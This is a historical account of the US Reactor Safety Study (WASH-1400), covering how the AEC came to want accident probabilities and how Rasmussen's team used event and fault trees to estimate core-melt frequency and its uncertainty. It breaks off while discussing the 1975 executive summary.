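# The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis Committee critique

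## Reactor accidents and the demand for a probability, 1957–1972

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was the first full calculation of how likely a commercial nuclear power plant is to have a severe accident and how many people the accident would kill. It is also called WASH-1400, its document number, and the Rasmussen Report, after its director Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Study estimated the chance of a core melt, the melting of a reactor's fuel, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and concluded that nuclear plants put the public at far less risk than fires, airplane crashes or dam failures. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the method was sound but that the Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC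 withdrew its endorsement of the Study's executive summary in January 1979. The method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts to estimate how often the whole system will fail and with what consequences, and is now a standard tool of reactor regulation.

The Study began under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in January 1975. The AEC had already tried and failed to quantify the risk of a major accident. It tried again in 1972, partly because of the physics of large reactors and partly because of its own political trouble.

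### How a reactor core melts

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The large American plants of the early 1970s held about 100 tons of uranium in metal rods, each half an inch thick and twelve feet long, inside a steel vessel full of water. The water carries away the heat and is needed for the chain reaction.

Operators or automatic circuits stop the chain reaction by driving control rods into the core, a rapid shutdown called a scram. The fuel still produces heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power, or more than 200 megawatts for a plant that normally produces 3,200 megawatts of heat. It falls quickly at first and then slowly, so the fuel needs cooling long after the reactor has stopped.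 Without cooling, the remaining water boils off and the fuel heats up to its melting point, about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit (2,800 degrees Celsius). As long as the fuel stays cool, it holds about 98 percent of the radioactivity in the core, so a release large enough to kill people outside the plant requires a melt.

Rasmussen's team distinguished two routes to a melt. In the first, a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, and the water, which is under 50 to 100 times the pressure in a car tire, flashes to steam and blows out through the hole. The hole can be anywhere from half an inch across to the three-foot width of a severed main pipe. The second route starts with a transient, which is any disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, such as the loss of electric power from the grid. Transients are ordinary events, and one leads to a melt only if every system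 for removing decay heat fails, or if the reactor fails to shut down and keeps producing more heat than the cooling systems can remove.

Plants have an emergency core cooling system for a loss of coolant, with pumps, valves and separate water supplies that can refill the reactor vessel. It has high-pressure equipment mainly for small breaks, low-pressure equipment mainly for large ones, and spare components in case some do not start. The reactor and this equipment are surrounded by the containment, a nearly leak-tight building with water sprays or pools that wash radioactive material out of the air inside. The containment would delay a release, but Rasmussen's team expected it to fail eventually after a complete melt in a large reactor. The mildest failure would be for the molten fuel to melt through the concrete floor within half a day to a day, because the soil would then trap most of the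 radioactive material that escaped. A containment that burst above ground would release more.

### Stating a very small probability

Analysts give the frequency of such accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. When the Study appeared, American commercial plants had accumulated roughly 200 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate had been one melt in 500 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no melt in 200 would still have been about two in three. The record was therefore far too short to establish a rate of one in 20,000, let alone one in a million. Anyone who wanted the number had to calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches, for which engineers did have records.

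Those failure rates are uncertain too, which makes the result uncertain. The uncertainty tends to be a ratio, so the true rate may be, for example, five times the estimate or a fifth of it. Analysts often express this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. They quote the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and an error factor. Multiplying and dividing the median by the error factor gives the ends of a range that, by convention, usually has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

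An analyst who gets the median frequency of an accident right but understates the uncertainty will also understate how many accidents to expect on average. Suppose the median is one in 10,000 reactor-years and the error factor is 5, so that the range runs from one in 50,000 to one in 2,000. The mean is higher than the median because the values at the top of the range raise it by more than the values at the bottom lower it. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is ln(error factor)/1.645. With an error factor of 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about one in 6,200. If the factor should have been 10, the range runs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 and the mean is 2.7 times the median, or about one in 3,800. At an error factor of 100, the mean would be fifty times the median. In the executive summary, Rasmussen's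 team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of 5 in each direction.

### WASH-740 and the update the AEC did not publish

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), traces the wish for a probability back to 1950. The AEC's safety advisers were then worried about runaway accidents at the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, and noted that proof that a disaster had only a one-in-a-million probability would settle their concern. General Electric, which ran the reactors, tried to show this but failed for lack of operating experience and computing power. In 1955, C. Rogers McCullough of the AEC's reactor safety committee said publicly that absolute safety was impossible and that the aim was an "acceptable calculated risk" (Goumri, 2022). The AEC licensed plants without calculating the probability of accidents.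 It required designers to show that each plant could withstand a prescribed list of accidents with wide margins and several layers of protection.

The first official estimates of the damage from a reactor catastrophe date from 1957, when Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would help compensate the victims of a nuclear accident. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how much an accident could cost. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the analysis, which the AEC published as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, or WASH-740. In its worst case, the report assumed that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat suddenly lost its coolant and that emergency cooling and containment both failed. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

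The damage estimates in WASH-740 were upper limits, which suited the report's purpose, and no commercial plant was yet running in the United States. The report calculated the harm carefully, but for the likelihood the AEC had only a poll of experts, who thought the probability of such an accident was "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor-year. The AEC conceded at the time that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the damage estimates, and Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

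In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping for better news. Brookhaven's new figures were worse because reactors had grown, and a larger reactor contains more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC looked for a probability that would put these figures in context and obtained two estimates. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, used the little operating data available and concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With the 1,000 reactors that planners then foresaw, that allowed up to two major accidents a year. Other analysts combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and estimated a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per reactor-year.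 In the view of the AEC's regulatory staff, even the highest probability in that range meant that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident.

The two estimates differed by five to thirteen orders of magnitude. The regulatory staff judged them useless, which seems right, because the first rested on too few reactor-years to rule out much and there was no experience against which to check the optimism of the second. The AEC did not publish the update. It fell back on its qualitative approach to safety and presented the absence of numbers as a strength.

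### Safety comes to depend on probability

That position became harder to hold after 1966, when AEC reviewers examined plans for two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. Early power reactors had about a tenth of the output, and engineers believed that their containments would survive a core melt. In the new reactors, decay heat was enough to drive molten fuel through the vessel and breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the fuel would keep going to China. Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger and more varied barriers. General Electric argued for making emergency cooling so reliable that nobody would need to consider a melt, and an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory broadly agreed. The AEC moved its research funding from the behavior of molten cores to tests of emergency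 cooling.

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, saw that as long as the containment held in every case, the worst accident did no harm to the public and its likelihood hardly mattered. Once the containment could fail, defenders of nuclear power had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable. In his words, "reactor safety became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'" *The Aviation Paradox*, a later critique of attempts to calculate reactor reliability, regards the change as a loss. It holds that early studies such as WASH-740 scrutinized the consequences of disasters, and that WASH-1400 ended the scrutiny by "proving" that major disasters were too improbable to consider. That is too strong for WASH-1400, which calculated deaths, illnesses and property damage at length, but it fits the AEC's position in the late 1960s rather well.

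The AEC now relied on accidents being improbable but could not state their probability with any confidence, as a dispute over scrams showed. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, pointed out that transients happen at every plant about once a year. He estimated that scrams fail about once in a thousand attempts, so with 1,000 reactors a transient without a scram could happen every year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Much of the gap came from common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes several components fail together. If two relays each fail once in a thousand attempts, both fail together once in a million attempts, but only if the failures are independent. A manufacturing defect shared by both relays makes that multiplication invalid, and such a defect had disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor. Experts in the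 United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

As a result of this dispute, the AEC's staff informally wrote down a target of one in a million for a major accident, and one in ten million for any single way one could happen. The target had an obvious defect, since confirming it from experience would take generations of reactor operation. Advisers on Hanford had named the same one-in-a-million figure in 1950, and the experts polled for WASH-740 had guessed it too.

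Outside the AEC, others were working out how to use such numbers if they could be trusted. Bell Laboratories had devised fault trees in 1962 for the American missile program, to trace a system's failure back to the failures of its components. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactors on a whole range of accidents, each with its probability and its release of radioactive iodine. His limit line was stricter for large accidents than simple proportion would require, because he thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the risks and benefits of different technologies and concluded that nuclear power was safer than almost any other. Starr believed that excessive caution among nuclear experts had made the public irrationally anxious and that such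 comparisons would win it over, which made his approach attractive to the AEC.

### Commissioning the Study

The immediate pressure came from requests for the AEC's old update of WASH-740. Antinuclear groups had asked for it and the AEC had refused. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked, the AEC refused again but promised a new revision. In early 1971 it assigned its regulatory staff to produce one with probabilities, so that readers could compare nuclear power with other technologies, as Starr had done. The plan allowed for a few people and about $200,000, but the staff were overloaded with license applications and made no progress. The eventual Reactor Safety Study took 60 people, three years and about $4 million.

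New environmental law required the AEC to describe the hazards of each plant in an impact statement. The AEC left out the worst accidents, which it labeled Class 9, because it put their probability at about one in 100 million. That figure was a judgment, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for it. In 1971 a federal appeals court, in the *Calvert Cliffs* case, ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards. The Joint Committee, the AEC's overseer and ally in Congress, faced proposals to break up the AEC and wanted to regain the initiative. In late 1971 it pressed for the stalled work on the advice of Saul Levine, an AEC staff member on loan to the committee.

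In January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on performance standards for emergency core cooling, the system on which its whole safety case had rested since the Ergen task force. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with the official position, and even members of the Joint Committee showed interest in breaking up the agency. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a blog post by the NRC's historian, traces WASH-1400's later troubles to the AEC's role as a promoter of nuclear power. Officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but until the late 1960s engineers had neither the data nor accepted methods to show it.

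The AEC's credibility was low, so it looked for an outsider. In March 1972 Hanauer met Rasmussen to plan the work. Rasmussen proposed to combine fault trees, faster computers and the growing body of operating data. Hanauer, who had spent years rejecting bad probability estimates, was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wrote. Rasmussen warned of "a significant lack of precision" in the result. Hanauer accepted that the team might have to learn by trying, since a study of consequences alone would repeat WASH-740 and leave the risk unquantified. Both men knew that earlier calculations of this kind had gone wrong, but they went ahead because the AEC wanted a probability estimate.

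The AEC's formal charter for the Study, dated August 4, 1972, called for "some meaningful conclusions about the risks of nuclear accidents using current technology", but cautioned that the state of knowledge would probably not allow a complete analysis of low-probability accidents with the desired precision. The team was to consider the uncertainty and the resulting range in its predictions. The results "of necessity will be imprecise in some aspects", but the work would be an important first step in developing methods of quantitative risk analysis. This is a fairly demanding standard for judging the finished Study, because it makes the honest statement of uncertainty part of the assignment.

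The commissioners and managers above Rasmussen had other hopes for the study. R. E. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, thought the new report would "bury" WASH-740. James Schlesinger, the chairman, expected it to show that existing designs were grossly conservative. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, feared a repetition of the failed WASH-740 update and did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing probabilities. The nuclear industry similarly saw little reason to calculate deaths if accidents proved very improbable. Ramey also had the team add a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, airplanes and elevators, which grew into the executive summary. Levine, who joined as staff director, wanted a tool that would help regulators with problems such as failed scrams.

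The Study's independence is therefore open to question. According to the NRC's published text, the team worked under its general charter and "received no other direction" from the AEC. But Wellock, drawing on a notebook kept by Tom Murley, an AEC staff member assigned to help Rasmussen, writes that Ramey micromanaged many aspects of the work, including staff assignments, and that the commission at first restricted the analysis of consequences. The notebook is the better evidence on this point because Murley wrote it during the events and was not trying to reassure the public. It shows interference with the Study's scope and presentation, but not that anyone dictated the probabilities.

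The restriction ended in the spring of 1973. A lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the 1965 update, and the AEC concluded that it would have to release it, including its estimate of 45,000 deaths. Even Ramey now thought a new study that included probabilities would be useful. At the end of May, Rasmussen gave the commission rough estimates of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects and one in 10 billion years for a worst case of 1,400 early deaths. Ramey agreed to let him study probabilities and consequences together. Rasmussen's team had done little fault-tree work by then, and he had based the estimates on the chance that the reactor vessel would burst, an event that the finished Study found too rare to contribute to the overall risk.

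## How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk, 1972–1975

In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the AEC rough figures based on a single event, the bursting of a reactor vessel. Over the next two years his team replaced them with a calculation that covered about a thousand sequences of failures ending in a core melt. The team estimated how often each kind of sequence would occur, how much radioactivity would escape, and how many people it would kill in different weather. The AEC circulated a draft in August 1974. The NRC published the final version in October 1975, after the team had received about 90 comment letters.

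The work took about 70 man-years, most of it at AEC headquarters. About ten AEC employees worked there with specialists from companies and national laboratories. Boeing supplied fault-tree analysts, Sandia Laboratories helped with failure data and the model of harm outside the plant, and a Battelle laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, studied how molten fuel behaves.

### Two plants

The analysis needed detailed knowledge of how a plant was built, so the team chose two plants to represent all the others, each the largest of its type that was about to start operating. Surry 1, in Virginia, has a pressurized water reactor with an electrical output of 788 megawatts. High pressure keeps the reactor's water liquid, and the water passes its heat to a second circuit that makes steam for the turbine. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, has a boiling water reactor of 1,065 megawatts, in which the cooling water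 itself boils and drives the turbine. Surry's containment is a large building, while Peach Bottom's is considerably smaller and uses a pool of water to condense escaping steam. This difference in containment had a large effect on the estimates of what would happen after a core melt.

### Event trees and fault trees

The team first planned to use fault trees for the whole job. Fault trees suit a single system whose failure the analyst has already named, but they do not easily produce the list of accidents the analyst must start with, because a nuclear plant's safety systems depend on one another and on what has already gone wrong. The team therefore borrowed the decision tree, which business analysts use to lay out the possible results of a choice, and called it an event tree.

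Rasmussen's team explained the method using the example of a large pipe break. The analyst asks four yes-or-no questions, in the order in which the answers affect the accident: whether the plant has electric power, whether emergency cooling works, whether the systems that remove radioactivity from the containment air work, and whether the containment holds. The answers give 16 possible paths, but the other systems need electricity, so the eight paths that begin with a loss of power reduce to one. The analyst then multiplies the frequency of the break by the probability of each failure along a path. The probabilities of success hardly affect the result, because a system that fails less than one time in ten works with a probability close to 1.

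The analysts allowed a system's failure probability to differ between paths, since emergency cooling, for example, may be less reliable if the containment sprays have already failed. They also built a second set of trees to describe how the containment would fail after a melt. On every tree, they assumed that each system either worked or failed. They counted most doubtful cases as failures, and they treated any partial melt as a complete one because nobody could calculate the intermediate cases with reasonable certainty. Both choices raised the estimated risk. The analysts later tried to remove excessive pessimism from the sequences that mattered most.

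Fault trees then supplied most of the failure probabilities. One of the team's examples was the loss of electric power to the safety systems, which need alternating current to run the pumps and direct current to run the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either current causes the failure, so an "or" gate joins the two losses and the analyst adds their probabilities. If each has a probability of 0.001, the safety systems lose power with a probability of about 0.002.

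A plant can get alternating current from the grid or from its own diesel generators, and it loses the supply only if both fail. An "and" gate joins these two failures, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the grid is down one time in 50 and that the diesels then fail to start one time in 20. The probability of having no alternating current is 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. The second number has to be the chance that the diesels fail when the grid is already down because, as with the scram relays, a shared cause could disable both.

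An analyst continues down the tree until every branch ends in something with a failure record, such as a valve, a switch or an operator's action. Rasmussen's team was fairly open about the method's weaknesses. Two competent analysts could draw quite different trees for the same system, and each had to decide which causes were too unlikely to pursue. No one could prove that a complex tree included every important path to failure.

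### Failure rates, human error and common causes

Commercial reactors had run for too short a time to give reliable failure rates for most components, so the team used records from a wider range of industries, including fossil-fueled power stations and chemical plants, where pumps and valves work under broadly similar conditions. In an accident, the equipment might also have to work in hot steam and intense radiation, so specialists raised the failure rates for those conditions. Other engineers checked whether a selection of important components met their design specifications, and the team adjusted the failure rates for those that did not.

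The resulting data were imprecise. For most components, the top of the plausible range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, which corresponds to an error factor of about 3 or 10. For a few, it was 1,000 times the bottom.

The trees also included operator errors and failures caused by testing and maintenance, which in many cases contributed more to the failure of a system than broken hardware did. After a large pipe break at Surry, for example, emergency cooling first draws on stored water, and operators must later realign the system to recirculate the water that has collected in the building. The team's figures imply that recirculation would fail roughly one time in a hundred, mostly because of human error.

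The team judged common-cause failures, which the Study called common mode failures, to be the most uncertain part of its work. There seemed to be too many possible interactions among components for anyone to examine them all. The analysts accounted for some of them in the trees. If the loss of one system disabled a second, they gave the second a failure probability of 1. They extended the fault trees far enough to show hardware that several systems shared, and looked for places where one person might make the same mistake on several components. They also calculated the largest difference an undiscovered common cause could make, and re-examined the systems where that difference would be large. Finally, engineers rechecked the most important sequences for dependencies that the trees had missed.

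The team believed that this had dealt with the problem, and pointed out that its estimates closely matched the measured failure rates of whole systems wherever these existed. This was a useful check, particularly after the wildly unrealistic estimates of the 1960s, but it covered only systems that fail often enough to have a record. Core melts mostly require several rare failures together, and for most of those there was no measured rate to compare with.

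### One accident worked through

One of the most important accidents at Surry starts with a loss of grid power, which experience suggested would happen about once every five years, or 0.2 times per reactor-year. The reactor shuts down, but the core still produces decay heat. The plant's normal method of removing heat needs grid power, so the auxiliary feedwater system, a separate set of pumps, has to supply water to carry the heat away. The fault tree gave this system a failure probability of 0.00015 under these conditions. If grid power came back within about an hour, the operators could return to the normal method in time. Records suggested a one-in-five chance that it would not come back that quickly.

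The frequency of a core melt by this route is therefore:

0.2 per year × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year, or 6 in a million.

What happens next depends on when the electricity returns. About half the time it would return between one and three hours after the start, soon enough for the sprays and other containment systems to work. In the other half they would have no power, which leaves 3 melts per million reactor-years. The team then gave a probability of about 0.6 that steam and gas pressure would burst the containment above ground:

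0.000003 × 0.6 ≈ 0.000002 per year, or 2 in a million.

This is one of the worst kinds of release that the Study considered. The Study also estimated a probability of about 0.2 that the core would instead melt through the floor, with a much smaller release.

The middle figure in the first calculation reflects how losing grid power makes the auxiliary feedwater system more likely to fail. When grid power is available, the system fails with a probability of only 0.00004. Some of its pumps are electric, and without the grid they rely on diesel generators. One of the diesels at Surry could serve either of the plant's two reactors. In a blackout it would go to one reactor and leave the other without power for some of its pumps. Using the ordinary failure rate would have underestimated the accident's probability by a factor of nearly four. The AEC's licensing staff were already discouraging shared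 diesels, so newer plants might not have had the problem.

### Which accidents dominated

The team's main results for the two plants were as follows. All the figures are medians.

| Plant | Accident | How often it begins | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | Pipe break of ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 reactor-years | 20 |
| Surry | Pipe break of 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 reactor-years | 6 |
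| Surry | Pipe break above 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 3 |
| Surry | Transient, then loss of heat removal | Mostly loss of grid power, 1 in 5 reactor-years | About 9 |
| Surry | Failure of two check valves | Leads directly to a melt | 4 |
| Surry | Burst reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million reactor-years | 0.1 |
| Peach Bottom | Transient, then loss of heat removal | About 10 transients a year | 20 |
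| Peach Bottom | Transient, then failure to shut down | About 10 transients a year | 10 |

At Surry, the smallest pipe breaks contributed about seven times as much as the largest. They are ten times more frequent, and the high-pressure pumps that deal with them are not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps that deal with large breaks. The vessel rupture behind Rasmussen's 1973 estimate had become negligible and would have to be about 100 times more likely to make a difference.

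At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks hardly mattered, because the emergency cooling systems worked better in combination. The plant's risk came from ordinary shutdowns. About ten shutdowns a year require the systems that remove decay heat, and the team estimated a 1.6-in-a-million chance per shutdown that all of these systems would fail. That gives 16 in a million a year, which the team rounded to 20. The second line concerns the failure to shut down, the subject of the AEC's dispute with General Electric. The team put this failure at about one in a million for Peach Bottom and about 4 in 100,000 for Surry's shutdown systems. Both figures are lower than outside experts had suggested a few years earlier and far higher than General Electric's. The comparison is loose, because the experts and the team may have defined the failure differently.

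The check-valve accident was probably the Study's most useful discovery. Surry's reactor coolant is at 2,250 pounds per square inch, but its low-pressure emergency cooling system was designed for only 600. Two check valves in series, which let water flow in only one direction, separate the two systems. If both valves failed, the high pressure would almost certainly rupture the weaker piping, and the plant would lose both its coolant and the emergency system meant to replace it. Because the break would be in a building outside the containment, radioactivity could escape without passing through the containment.

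Both valves had to fail to cause the accident, but there was no way to detect that one had stuck open, so the plant could be left with only one working valve without anyone knowing. The team calculated that testing each valve separately every month would cut the risk about twentyfold. At 4 in a million reactor-years, this path was a small part of the total melt frequency, but it was the largest contributor to the frequency of the worst releases at Surry. This case is a good argument for event trees, which required the analysts to consider how one failure would affect the next system.

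### Fires, earthquakes and other outside causes

The table covers failures that start inside the plant's own systems. The team considered outside causes separately, mostly with simpler arguments. For earthquakes, it combined estimates of how often the ground would shake with estimates of how much damage the shaking would do. A melt would generally require two safety systems to fail. If an earthquake had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling each system, its chance of disabling both could range from one in a million, if the failures were independent, to one in a thousand, if they always happened together. The team used 3 in 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Its final estimate was one earthquake-induced melt in 10 million reactor-years, give or take a factor of ten. It judged that tornadoes, floods, aircraft crashes and flying fragments of a broken turbine also added little to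 the risk.

The analysts first judged, without a calculation, that a large electrical fire was unlikely to cause a serious release. After a fire burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, the team estimated how close the fire had come to damaging the core. From this it calculated that fires would cause about 10 core melts per million reactor-years, some 20 percent of the figure for all other causes and more than the figure for all large pipe breaks at Surry. The team concluded that its original judgment was still reasonable because the addition lay within the uncertainty of its other results, but it conceded that a calculation based on one fire might not apply widely.

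The team left sabotage out of the calculation because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. They argued that nuclear plants were hard to sabotage and that a successful attack would do no more damage than the worst accident in the Study.

### From a core melt to the number of deaths

The harm from a melt depends largely on how the containment fails, so the team sorted the sequences by the amount and timing of the radioactivity they would release. It used a computer program to calculate releases for 38 representative cases at Surry and 23 at Peach Bottom. From these it defined nine release categories for Surry, seven with a melt, and five for Peach Bottom, four with a melt.

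In Surry's category 7, the core melts through the floor and only about 0.002 percent of its radioactive iodine escapes into the air. In category 2, which includes the worked example and the check-valve accident, 70 percent escapes. The frequency was 40 per million reactor-years for category 7 and 8 per million for category 2. Uncertainty about the releases made the boundaries between categories inexact, so the team moved 10 percent of each category's probability into the next larger category and 10 percent into the next smaller one.

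About one core melt in five at Surry would release a fifth or more of the core's iodine. At Peach Bottom, more than nine melts in ten would release at least a tenth of it, because gases from the melting core would burst the small containment, usually well before the fuel could reach the ground. A melt was about half as likely at Peach Bottom as at Surry, but on average it would release much more radioactive material.

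For the harm outside the plant, the team calculated how a cloud of 54 radioactive isotopes would spread downwind. It took 90 samples of real weather from a year of hourly records, spread over the seasons and divided equally between day and night. It did this for each of six locations typical of American reactor sites. Census data gave the number of people at each distance in 16 directions around the 68 sites where the first 100 large reactors stood or would stand. The three most populous directions in each group of sites kept their own figures, so that averaging would not hide the worst places for the wind to blow. In all, the computer worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The probability of each was the product of the three separate probabilities:

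P(release) × P(weather) × P(population).

This multiplication assumes the three are independent. Violent weather might conceivably cause an accident, but the team argued that it would also disperse the radioactivity so quickly that the harm would be small.

The model added up the radiation that people would receive from the passing cloud, from contaminated ground, and from what they breathed or ate. It assumed that people within about 25 miles downwind would leave, at speeds based on evacuations from non-nuclear emergencies. In the model, a whole-body dose of 320 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill almost nobody, 510 rads would kill half of those exposed, and 750 rads would kill almost everybody. For cancers in later decades, it used a rate of about 100 deaths per million man-rem, a unit that adds together the doses of everyone exposed. The model also counted illnesses, genetic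 effects and the cost of lost land and buildings, including $17,000 for each person who would have to move away permanently.

The worst case in the calculation was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. It required one of the largest releases, which would follow somewhat fewer than one melt in ten; the worst weather, which occurs less than 10 percent of the time; and a wind toward one of the densest populations, which lie in less than 1 percent of directions. Any given melt therefore had less than one chance in 10,000 of causing it. About one melt in 170 would cause more than ten early deaths, and about one in 500 would cause more than 100.

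### The median and the range

The team combined the uncertain failure rates with a Monte Carlo calculation. A computer drew a random value from each component's distribution, calculated the failure probability of the whole system with those values, and repeated this many times. The results gave the median and 90 percent range for the system's failure probability. The team used lognormal distributions throughout and reported that, with ranges this wide, the exact shape of the distribution made little difference.

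In such a calculation, multiplying estimates with independent errors widens the range of uncertainty, while adding them can narrow it. If two components must both fail, and each failure probability has an error factor of 10, the factor for the product is about 26, because the squares of the logarithms of the error factors add. If ten accidents of equal size each have an error factor of 10, the factor for their sum is only about 3, because some of the estimates will be too high and others too low. This cancellation disappears if the errors have a common source, for instance if the same records made all ten estimates too optimistic.

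The median of a sum is also higher than the sum of the medians, for the same reason that the mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median. In the example with ten accidents, it would be about twice as high. The effect was smaller in the Study, but it partly explains why the Surry rows in the table add up to about 42 melts per million reactor-years and the Surry release categories to about 60. Transfers between neighboring categories account for some of the remaining difference.

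The estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years is a weighted average of the results for Surry, a pressurized water reactor plant, and Peach Bottom, a boiling water reactor plant. The melt categories add up to about 60 in a million per reactor-year at Surry and about 29 in a million at Peach Bottom. The first 100 reactors would include about twice as many pressurized water reactors as boiling water reactors, so the team gave Surry twice the weight. The average, (60 + 60 + 29) ÷ 3, is about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000 reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that this figure is a median when it compared the Study with its own later analysis of the same two plants.

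The study's uncertainty ranges varied by item. At Surry, the error factor was about 10 for large pipe breaks, mainly because nobody knew how often large pipes break, and about 3 for the smallest breaks. Peach Bottom's most likely melt category had a median of 20 in a million, with a range of 5 to 80 in a million. If the executive summary's factor of 5 also applies to the core-melt figure, the range is one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 reactor-years.

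### The Study's own account of its limits

The team had its own doubts at the start, because earlier calculations of failure in engineered systems had mostly produced probabilities far smaller than experience supported. It wrote that the same techniques would have made its own predictions "equally unbelievable", but it thought its treatment of dependent failures had overcome this problem.

The Reactor Safety Study also made a rough check of its final estimate, a core-melt rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Commercial and military reactors together had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which suggested a rate below one in 1,000. In other fields large accidents are rarer than small ones, and power reactors had not yet had even small ones of this kind. The estimate was only 20 times lower than one in 1,000, so the study concluded that the true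 figure should not be significantly higher than the estimate. This is weak support, because a record of that length could well have been just as clean at ten times the estimated rate. Military reactors also differ from commercial ones, and a core can melt without affecting the public.

The team responded to the poor quality of its data by arguing that risk assessment does not need great accuracy. An engineer comparing two designs needs to know their reliability to within a factor of about 3. Someone estimating the risk of very rare accidents can accept whatever accuracy the data allow and then judge whether the result is meaningful. The team thought an error of "a factor of 10 or more" in such small probabilities could often do little harm to the usefulness of the result.

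A tenfold difference in the estimated chance of a core melt would not change the answer to whether reactors kill more people than cars do, but it would matter to a regulator with 100 reactors. At one in 20,000 per reactor per year, the country would have a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. At ten times that rate, the annual chance would be one in 20, and a melt within two decades would be more likely than not.

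The team assumed that its results for two plants could be extended to 100, and it promised further work to test this. It argued that any error would overstate the risk. Surry and Peach Bottom were the 24th and 34th large plants to start up, and their designs dated from 1966. The 100th plant would have a 1971 design, and the AEC had tightened its requirements in the meantime. Airplanes and cars had also become safer with experience, though the team added that improvement in reactors would depend heavily on competent, well-supported regulators and safety research.

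The argument is reasonable for the average plant but less informative about the spread between plants, which the Study's findings suggest could be large. Two of the main contributors to serious releases at Surry depended on details such as a shared diesel generator and the way operators tested a pair of valves. Another plant of the same age might have had neither problem, or a different and worse one. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later analyzed several plants, it found that the important accident sequences differed substantially from plant to plant.

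Planners expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000. Multiplying the estimated yearly chance of a core melt at one plant by 1,000 would have given a five percent chance of a melt somewhere each year. The study team called that calculation invalid because it assumed that reactors would not improve in 25 years. The team advised against applying its results to more than 100 plants or for more than five to ten years.

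## What the 1975 report told the public

The NRC issued a 12-page executive summary for the public, few of whom were likely to read the Study's main report or its eleven appendices. Rasmussen's team gave its conclusions on the first three pages, with three charts and a table, and used the rest to answer 21 questions, such as whether a reactor can explode like an atom bomb. It cannot, because the fuel contains too little uranium-235. The team concluded that the risks to the public were "comparatively small". It said reactor accidents would be far rarer than other kinds of accident and would do no more harm, and often much less.

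The Lewis Committee later called the summary a poor description of the full report. The problem was mostly which numbers the team chose to show and what it put next to them, rather than errors in the numbers themselves.

### The chance of a core melt

The report gives the chance of a core melt on page 8, in answer to the eleventh question, not in the first three pages. It puts the chance at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980.

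For specialists, this was the Study's most surprising result. Wellock writes that the draft's estimate of one in 17,000 "broke the spell" of the old one-in-a-million figure. Readers of the summary would not have learned that the calculated figure was about fifty times higher than the one the AEC had hoped to confirm.

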